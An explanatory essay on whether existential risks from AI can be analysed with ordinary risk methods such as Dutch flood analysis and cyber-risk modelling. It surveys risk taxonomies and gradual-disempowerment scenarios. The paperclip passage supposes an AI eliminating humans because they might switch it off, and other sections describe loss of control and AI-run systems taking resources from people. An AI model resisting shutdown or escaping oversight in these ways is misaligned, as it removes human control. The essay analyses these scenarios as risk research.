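# Whether existential risks from AI can be analysed with the same methods as security, economic and societal risks

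## What the question is and what a risk analysis does

Analysts commonly sort the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) into security, economic, societal and existential risks. Security risks come from people who use AI to attack others, for example by launching cyberattacks or making biological weapons with its help. Economic risks are possible losses of jobs, income or financial stability. Societal risks are threats to things people share, such as reliable information and trust in institutions. Existential risks threaten humanity as a whole, in the worst case by killing everyone. Researchers study fraud, unemployment and misinformation with models, tests and records of past cases. They disagree about whether the same methods work for an existential catastrophe, which nobody has observed.

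The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), publicly backed Coxon. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The news site GDN Online noted that Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and did not explain how later ones might wipe people out.

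Some critics accused the AI companies of hyping their products. Others criticised the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". The strength of that objection depends on how much an ordinary risk analysis relies on data.

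### The steps of a risk analysis

The international guideline on the subject, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), has a plain sequence of stages: identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them, treat them, then monitor and review. For the analysis itself, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer takes the form of a table in which each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole set of rows:

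R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. They also added one more row, number N + 1, for all the scenarios nobody has thought of, and the analyst has to give that row a probability too.

Flooding in the Netherlands is a good example because the Dutch have worked through every step and written the results into law. About two-thirds of the country is vulnerable to flooding, and a storm surge in 1953 killed 1,836 people. The account below draws mainly on the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016).

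The work starts with hazards, or sources of danger, which here are the sea, the major rivers and the large lakes. Risk depends on both the hazard and the safeguards against it. Kaplan and Garrick compared crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The ocean is the same hazard both times, but the risk is lower in the liner because it is a much better safeguard than the rowboat.

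Engineers then develop scenarios by asking which water levels and waves could strike a dike, where it might breach, how fast the hole would grow and how the water would spread past raised roads and railway lines. A flood can happen in almost endlessly many ways, so the engineers choose a limited set of scenarios to represent them all and give each one a probability.

Likelihood is the step where flood analysis looks least like simple counting. Measurements of high water cover perhaps a hundred years, but for decades the standard for the west of the country concerned a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, so engineers had to extend the curve far beyond the record. The strength of the dikes adds more doubt, because soil surveys often sample the ground at points dozens or hundreds of metres apart. The Expertise Network therefore treats the probability of flooding as a subjective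 probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something given what they know, rather than a measured frequency. In its example, engineers judge a breach of a new dam much less likely once the reservoir has filled and the dam has held, although the dam itself has not changed.

Gold complains that figures like Hubinger's are subjective beliefs built mostly from judgement. The Dutch flood figures are also subjective beliefs, but they are based on a century of water levels, soil samples, the physics of water and earth, and experience of real breaches.

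The engineers also use some of that material to estimate severity. For each scenario, they combine the depth and speed of the water with data on who lives in its path. Past floods suggest that about 1 in 100 people in a flooded area die, and as many as 1 in 10 in small, deep polders (low-lying land behind dikes) that fill quickly.

Next the analyst compares the result with a tolerable level. The Dutch government has decided that nobody behind the dikes should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. The calculation for any one place is short:

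individual risk = probability of flooding × mortality × (1 − share of people evacuated in time)

If mortality in a large, deep polder is 0.01 and nobody evacuates beforehand, the yearly probability of flooding can be at most 1 in 1,000 to keep the individual risk at 1 in 100,000. In a small polder with a mortality of 0.1, it can be at most 1 in 10,000. If nine in ten people can leave in time, the permissible probability is ten times higher in both polders.

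A cost-benefit test is used alongside this limit. Economists add the cost of stronger dikes to the losses they expect from floods, counting each death as 6.7 million euros, and look for the level of protection at which the total is lowest. If that level is stricter than the individual limit requires, it becomes the basis for the standard. The government looked separately at the chance of very large death tolls, since one disaster with thousands of victims shocks a country more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. Six stretches of dike in the southwest got standards that take this risk into account.

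The Expertise Network calls the question of how safe is safe enough a societal and political one. The limit of 1 in 100,000 cannot itself be calculated. Based on figures in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, traffic kills about 4 in 100,000 people in the Netherlands each year, and people there still choose to drive.

The last step is action, and the Dutch are paying for stronger dikes without waiting for another flood like the one in 1953 to confirm the estimates. The government's Delta Programme aims to bring all the main flood defences up to standard by 2050, which may involve about 2,000 kilometres of dikes. Water authorities have so far upgraded 219 kilometres or declared them safe, and most of the main defences still fall short of the standard. Managers report on the state of their defences every twelve years, and new measurements can change the estimates.

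### Existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

For this purpose, Dutch law defines a flood as water that causes deaths or substantial economic damage in the area behind the dike. In the dispute over AI, the outcome is defined much less consistently. As Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

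The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. It covers outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. His examples include a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, both of which would leave people alive. Existential risk therefore includes more than extinction risk, which is the risk that all humans die.

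A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity may recover. Sources set very different thresholds for it. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), treated ten million deaths as enough for a global catastrophe and ten thousand as too few. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a forecasting project that uses a scale of disasters, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. A disaster at the top of that scale would kill some 800 million people but leave more than seven billion alive, so it would not be extinction and need not be existential.

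The statements of September 2026 concern different outcomes under these definitions. Hubinger spoke of all humans dying, which is extinction. Samuel Marks, a colleague at Anthropic, spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which is closer to existential risk. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die. That could be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that fits none of the definitions.

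The dates differ as well. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, and Shendruk then attached the year 2030 to Hubinger's figure. Even careful writers use the terms differently. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", the usual short form of existential risk, to mean only extinction caused by AI. Two people who quote the same percentage may mean different events, so an analyst needs to settle the outcome and the deadline before comparing either number with a limit.

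### Three senses of "the same methods"

People who disagree about whether existential risks from AI can be analysed with the same methods as other risks may be disagreeing about procedures, kinds of evidence, or how much proof is needed before acting. Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these questions.

**The same procedures** means identifying hazards, describing scenarios, estimating their likelihood and severity, comparing the results, and acting on them. In principle, these steps can be applied to existential risks, since Kaplan and Garrick's table can include a scenario in which everyone dies. Gowers multiplies probability by damage, as a Dutch engineer does, when he considers what mathematicians might contribute to AI safety. He calculates that if they lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives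 in expectation.

The trouble may start earlier, with the scenarios. The AI researcher Gary Marcus regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. If none exists, the analysis can use only the row for unimagined scenarios. The steps do not always need numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025) explains that a qualitative assessment can give its results as adjectives, calling one risk "small" and another bigger.

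Using **the same kinds of evidence** is harder. Security, economic and societal harms leave records. Shendruk points to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reported harms and near-harms, including the case of an 86-year-old woman who lost almost a million dollars to scammers using deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of the Canadian prime minister. There are no such records for human extinction. Kaplan and Garrick replied to people who refuse to use probability without data that statistics is the science of handling data, while probability is for handling the lack of it. That is a fair defence of stating a probability, but it doesn't show that 10% is a better number than 1% or 0.01%.

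Harford sees a partial way around the gap, since we can observe smaller losses and might learn something about larger ones from them. Dutch engineers do something similar when they use a hundred years of water levels to estimate the level in a storm expected once in ten thousand years. They can do this because they assume that ordinary high tides and extreme surges follow the same statistical distribution. It is far less clear that deepfake fraud and human extinction do, and an analyst who assumes so has already assumed much of the answer to whether the same methods apply.

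**The same standard of proof** concerns how firm the evidence must be, and how high the risk, before someone acts. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Spread evenly over a decade, 10% comes to about 1% a year, roughly a thousand times the risk of death from flooding that the Dutch government tolerates. Even a hundredth of Hubinger's figure would be about ten times that limit. A critic therefore gains little by arguing for a lower number against someone who applies the flood limit. The critic has to argue that the number has too little evidence behind it to be compared with the limit at all. There is a case for that, because if a guess were enough, anyone could demand action against any disaster they could imagine.

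Some people accept one step of an ordinary risk analysis for existential risks from AI and reject another. Gold thinks it reasonable to warn the public and explain how things could go wrong, which is the scenario step, and rejects only assigning a probability, for lack of evidence. Gowers is too uncertain to defend any position on the size of the risk, but he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are so high and he does not know how worried he ought to be. Joining a panel requires little sacrifice, so he asks for less proof than he would need to settle his own mind. A ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would require far more, and someone who shares Gowers's doubts could support the institute and still want stronger evidence before voting for the ban.

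## How AI risks are sorted into categories

An analyst has to identify a risk before estimating its probability, and usually starts from someone else's list. Researchers have drawn up dozens of lists of AI risks. Three of the most ambitious categorise the risks in quite different ways, and none has a heading for existential risk.

### Three lists

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They sort risks by what causes the harm. Malicious use covers fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and human autonomy. Wide use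 of AI can have these effects even if nobody misuses it and every system works as intended.

Classifying AI risks by who or what went wrong puts a chatbot that gives an incorrect date in the same category as an AI system that nobody can switch off, because no user intended the harm in either case. This makes sense for identifying the source of the harm, but it doesn't indicate how much harm to expect.

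The word "systemic" can also mislead. The EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, so an AI-assisted biological attack can be a systemic risk under EU law, while Bengio and colleagues count it as malicious use. The 2026 edition of their report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it deliberately leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included.

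Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled *The AI Risk Repository* from existing lists of AI risks. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers sorted the risks in two ways. The first is by origin, which covers whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether anyone intends it, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. According to the source documents, AI systems cause 42% of the risks and human decisions cause 38%, while the cause of the rest is mixed or unclear.

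The second scheme groups risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These are divided into 24 subdomains, and a single risk may belong to several. The average document in the collection covers only eight of the 24.

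The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists and experts, groups its findings into seven subjects: AI science; applications in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety; and governance. It places loss of control under security, systems and the environment, along with cyberattacks, flattering chatbots and electronic waste. This scheme differs from the Safety Report's, although Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the UN panel.

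| Risk | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Security, systems and environment |
| Biological weapons | Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse | Security, systems and environment |
| Job losses | Systemic risks | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Economy |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic risks | Human-computer interaction | Culture, flourishing, autonomy and child safety |

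In the press release from the United Nations (2026), the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, spoke of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species". The panel's seven groups do not include a separate one for risks to the human species.

Some of the untidiness comes from the word "risk". The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that people use it for an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. The paper's example of the second use is "insufficient testing", which is a risk only in the sense that it may lead to something bad. The MIT team's subdomains mix the first two uses. For example, the same domain includes competition between AI developers, which is a cause, and environmental harm, which is an outcome.

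Lists like these cover only scenarios, the first column of Kaplan and Garrick's table. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they affect one another, though experts have rated the 24 subdomains in a separate exercise. A risk can be in the list without appearing in the headings. Its place in the list does not show how important it is, since plagiarism and pandemics can each be a single entry.

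### Where the harm falls and how large it is

The four familiar categories of AI risk overlap because they are not all defined in the same way. "Security", "economic" and "societal" describe the field in which harm occurs, while "existential" describes the harm's size and permanence. A security risk that could cause human extinction therefore belongs in two categories.

A risk can be existential and also a security, economic or societal risk. An analyst who treats the four categories as alternatives will either count such a risk twice or miss it because no department covers it. The division between security, economic and societal risks is not perfectly clean either, since "security" usually implies an attacker and so also describes the cause.

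If a small group used an AI system to help it make a dangerous virus and then released the virus, the resulting pandemic would belong in all four categories of risk, which are security, economic, societal and existential.

A security analyst would focus on what happens before a pathogen is released, asking who the attackers are, which steps they could not have managed alone, and what could have stopped them. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The United Nations panel thinks AI is lowering the expertise such weapons require, but it says science cannot yet assess with confidence the actual danger of a deliberately created pandemic.

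Kasirzadeh uses COVID-19 to illustrate how a health crisis in one region can disrupt economies, supply chains and daily life across the world. An economist studying the pandemic would estimate the output and jobs lost to closed workplaces and borders. Someone who studies societal risk would ask whether people still trust health officials and whether false rumours about the virus keep them from treatment.

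When a virus is released, the existential question is whether anyone survives and, if so, whether the survivors can rebuild. The other risk categories concern the same release. In Kaplan and Garrick's table, a pandemic that kills 20 million people and one that kills everyone can have most of the same scenario and differ mainly in the damage column.

This overlap has a practical use. Everyone can die in such a pandemic only if at least ten million people do, and ten million can die only if someone releases the virus. For any given period, then:

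P(everyone dies) ≤ P(at least ten million die) ≤ P(release)

If a security analyst finds good evidence that the release of a virus is very unlikely, that is also evidence that extinction by this route is at least as unlikely. But a high chance of release would not establish a minimum chance of extinction, because extinction also depends on whether any virus could reach every person on Earth, which is a question for biologists and epidemiologists.

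### Three hard cases

Because existential risk includes permanent losses that people survive, its definition gives some results that look odd at first.

A worldwide dictatorship that took power with few deaths and never fell would count as an existential catastrophe, because people would permanently lose the chance to build something better. A measure based on deaths, like the Dutch limit for floods, would put the damage close to zero. This category is hard to apply because permanence can only be forecast. In the fiftieth year of such a regime, nobody could observe whether it would last another ten years or ten thousand.

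History offers some help with that forecast, but AI may make it less relevant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and people can refuse orders or join a coup. A government with automated police and soldiers would not have that weakness. Past dictatorships that fell are therefore a doubtful reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate how often something will happen) for a dictatorship with automated forces.

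If a war or plague killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt over two centuries, it would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. It would still exceed the top of the scale of disasters that Harford describes. Anyone who finds it absurd to rank a nearly bloodless dictatorship above a billion deaths is objecting to the weight the definition gives the distant future. Better methods will not remove that disagreement, because it is about values. The survivors also could not know in the first year whether civilisation would recover, so they could not yet tell whether the catastrophe was existential.

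The last case is a slow loss of human influence, in which machines take over one decision after another until people no longer have a say in anything important. If the loss is permanent, the end state fits the definition, but the loss may not happen on any particular day. Kasirzadeh quotes a passage in which Toby Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event and an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". An analyst who looks for such a moment could leave the slow case out of the table.

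### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Kasirzadeh addresses this gap by contrasting two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event. In Bostrom's paperclip story, a standard illustration, someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system gets rid of humans because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

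On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's ability to cope, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Many different AI systems cause the initial disruptions, each in its own area. The damage spreads along particular connections, for example from financial markets to governments, and each disruption makes the next one harder to contain. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

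She develops the idea through a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse in the blackout, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make cooperation harder, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

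Kasirzadeh invented the figures for a thought experiment, so the scenario shows at most that such a chain is conceivable. Its early links resemble real events, such as one power station's failure spreading through a grid or a small trading error setting off a string of automated responses. The last link is the weakest, because Kasirzadeh moves from worldwide disorder and war to possible irreversible collapse but says little about what would prevent the survivors from rebuilding. Without irreversible collapse, the scenario describes a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one.

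### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that requires neither a sudden takeover nor a collapse. In one version, the economy is booming at the end. They make their argument in six claims, some better supported than others.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. It does not claim that existing institutions are just, and it notes that past societies have seized property and committed genocide.

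Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why societal systems work as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and the systems depend on people for work and thought. They consider the second reason more important. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Companies sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Similarly, states have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

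The third claim is that people will lose both kinds of influence if AI takes over the work. The best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This supports the direction of the argument, but these states still need human police and civil servants, so they are only a mild form of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. It is also unclear how far AI has replaced workers. The United Nations panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data with effects close to zero.

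The fourth claim concerns incentives that already harm people. Companies have used algorithms to make online content more addictive because attention brings in money. More capable AI could find and exploit human weaknesses more efficiently, and whoever uses it would profit.

Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, the tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence public policy and attitudes to smoking. Attempts to repair one system can also strain another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

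The sixth claim is that all this could end with humans unable to control resources or influence what happens, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form, relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and comfortable while AI systems make most of the decisions. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

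The harsh form could lead to extinction. The mild form is existential only if a comfortable life without influence counts as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and reasonable people will differ about that. The argument for permanence is stronger here than in Kasirzadeh's scenario. To reverse the process, people would need votes that matter, labour they could withdraw or a credible threat of revolt, all of which they would have lost. The argument shows how the outcome could come about, but not how likely it is.

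### What ordinary methods can contribute

If ordinary harms can add up to an existential one, the methods for studying ordinary harms apply at least in part. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money these systems spend without supervision, and how much widely read or watched material people still create themselves. Economists have measured labour's share of GDP for generations. The other measures are straightforward but would need new surveys.

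Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She also suggests computer simulations of how disruptions reinforce one another. Researchers can test parts of these simulations against past financial crises or power cuts, but not the final step to an unrecoverable collapse.

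The larger difficulty is that early data may be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow at first as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before automation is complete. The model was inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The United Nations panel describes a similar full-automation scenario, in which labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero once machines can do about 80% of tasks. A government that tracked only wages might therefore see encouraging data until quite late.

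*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many systems at once. It rates the scenario "variable" on the other three of its six dimensions, which is a fair indication of how loosely anyone has specified it so far. Dutch engineers estimate rare storms by extending a curve beyond the record, but that method would fail here, because in models of this scenario the curve bends and the data from before the bend do not show where. The paper's flowchart runs from capable AI through wide use and lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. Labour economists could say a good deal about wide use and job losses, but much less about whether people would end up unable to survive.

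### Objections to the gradual route

Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds in the accumulative hypothesis lie, which is a serious weakness. Beyond such a threshold, a small shock can bring down a weakened system. In a footnote, she suggests that historical precedents, expert consensus and continuous monitoring could help to set the thresholds, but she leaves that work to others. A threshold can exist without anyone knowing where it is, but an analyst who cannot locate it can say only whether the danger is rising or falling, and has little basis for estimating the probability of collapse by a given date.

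A related complaint is that the model is too complicated to track or predict anything. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because it matches how the world works and shows where monitoring is needed. This only partly answers the complaint, because a realistic model can still be useless for prediction if nobody can measure its parts, and the monitoring she has in mind does not exist yet.

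People have recovered from the collapse of past civilisations, which suggests they could do so again. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the world also got through COVID-19. Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger reply. They argue that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down because they relied on people, and that AI could remove that reliance. Past recoveries might then no longer be a good guide, but only if AI replaces people almost everywhere, including in armies, police forces and government offices.

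In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts treat technology as a force that develops by its own logic while society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In both, he argues, feedback only makes matters worse. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

The criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario is largely fair. She does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors, and that companies will use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public. This explains why a single firm cannot refuse to automate, but it is less convincing about governments,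 which can impose rules on all firms at once. In the tobacco case, the industry delayed regulation for decades, but many countries then restricted smoking anyway.

Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. Opposition to AI therefore makes people less likely to lose power gradually and without conflict, but it does not make the future safe. It also gives analysts more scenarios to consider.

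If existential risks can accumulate from smaller harms, the term "existential risk" could come to cover almost anything. Campaigners could apply it to almost any cause by arguing that deepfakes, lost jobs or hacked refrigerators contribute to the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, but offers no firm test for telling which do. Kaplan and Garrick's table suggests one, because each row gives the damage from a whole scenario, not just from its first event. Losing a job is an economic harm, and mass unemployment becomes part of an existential scenario only when someone can describe the steps from there to a loss that people could never reverse, and give a reason to think that preventing the unemployment would make that loss less likely.

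## How security, economic and societal risks from AI are analysed

Gold and Shendruk object to estimates of human extinction because such estimates are not based on past cases. The objection implies a comparison with fields such as cybersecurity and labour economics, where analysts can study past cases. The strength of the objection depends partly on how good the analysis in those fields is.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven. They consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. For risks that may come with future AI capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Good evidence that a harm occurs may not show how often it occurs or how much AI adds to it. Police may know that criminals used a cloned voice in one fraud without knowing how many such frauds happened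 last year, or how many would have happened without AI. Bengio and colleagues note that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are.

### Cyberattacks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, the most mature attempt to put numbers on cyber risk in the way an insurer would. FAIR has three main factors. Threat event frequency is how often attackers try, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and loss magnitude is what a success costs the victim. In its simplest form:

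expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

In an invented example, criminals try 1,000 times a year to lock the files of small businesses in one region and demand a ransom. If 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $50 million a year. Analysts rarely know any of these figures exactly, so they give a range for each. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

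Jackson and colleagues argue that FAIR and similar methods fit AI poorly because they assume human attackers whose abilities change fairly slowly, and because they give analysts no way to trace how a particular AI capability would help with a particular part of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-step method that does trace this. It is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power.

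The first step is to choose scenarios. An attack has an attacker, a target and a method, and the lists that Murray and colleagues use give 560 combinations for cybersecurity alone. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and mostly keep scenarios that were common in the past and in which AI is likely to make a difference.

The second step is to split each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate. Murray and colleagues divide the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could attract new criminals and help existing ones work faster. They divide the chance that an attack succeeds into the chances of completing each step, all of which must succeed. In the invented example, the 1,000 attempts might come from 20 criminal groups that make 50 each. The 5% might be the product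 of a 20% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of then spreading through it and a 50% chance of then locking the files.

In the third step, analysts estimate the baseline, the risk without any help from AI, from records of past attacks and an expert reviewer's opinion. In the fourth, they choose indicators of what AI systems can do, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that such scores are an input to a risk estimate and do not measure the risk itself. For example, an AI system that can break into a practice network causes harm only if someone uses it against a real network.

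The fifth step is to estimate uplift, which is how much having an AI system raises someone's chance of carrying out a harmful task. Experts assume that a given test task is the hardest one an AI system can do, then estimate how likely attackers with that system would be to succeed at each step of an attack. In a version of a Delphi study, they give their estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Each estimate includes a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a figure for the expert's confidence that the true value lies between those two. The sixth step is to combine all the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

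To continue the invented example, suppose the experts think AI would bring in four more criminal groups, let each group make ten more attempts a year, and raise the chance of getting into a network from 20% to 30%.

| Factor (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 24 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.3 |
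| Chance of then spreading through it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $108 million |

No single factor rises by more than half, but the expected loss more than doubles, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 is 2.16. Errors also multiply, so if the true values of those three factors were each 50% higher than the experts thought, the expected loss would be more than three times their estimate.

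*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. These range from phishing by amateurs, who trick people into handing over passwords or money, to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers measured AI capabilities with the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

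Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses, and the process can take weeks or months. The researchers therefore used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight kinds of attack and had it play five different cybersecurity experts.

They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human experts. For probabilities, the two groups differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by up to 70%. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were, the results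 for the other eight models may be much too low.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average, so part of the fall does not reflect any expected change in crime. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They have more confidence in comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two models can produce very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which defence would help most.

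Murray and colleagues have checked parts of the method. In one test, they deliberately altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who disputed all three. This suggests that the reviewer could spot altered estimates, but experts who agree with one another can still all be wrong.

A comparison with actual losses would be a better test but is hard to carry out. Criminals do not publish their failures, and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputation. Jackson and colleagues add that public lists of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also run out of attacks without AI to compare with. Murray and colleagues predict that once AI systems can do all the BountyBench tasks, each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks in which it both locks and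 steals the victim's files. Security companies could test this prediction. Even if attacks did increase in this way, better AI might not be the cause, since defences and criminal habits change at the same time.

Jackson and colleagues contrast AI risk models with flood models, which analysts can check against flood records. But even that check works better for fairly common floods than for the extreme storms that Dutch engineers have to plan for.

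### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Researchers can also measure uplift directly by giving AI to some people and comparing them with others who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

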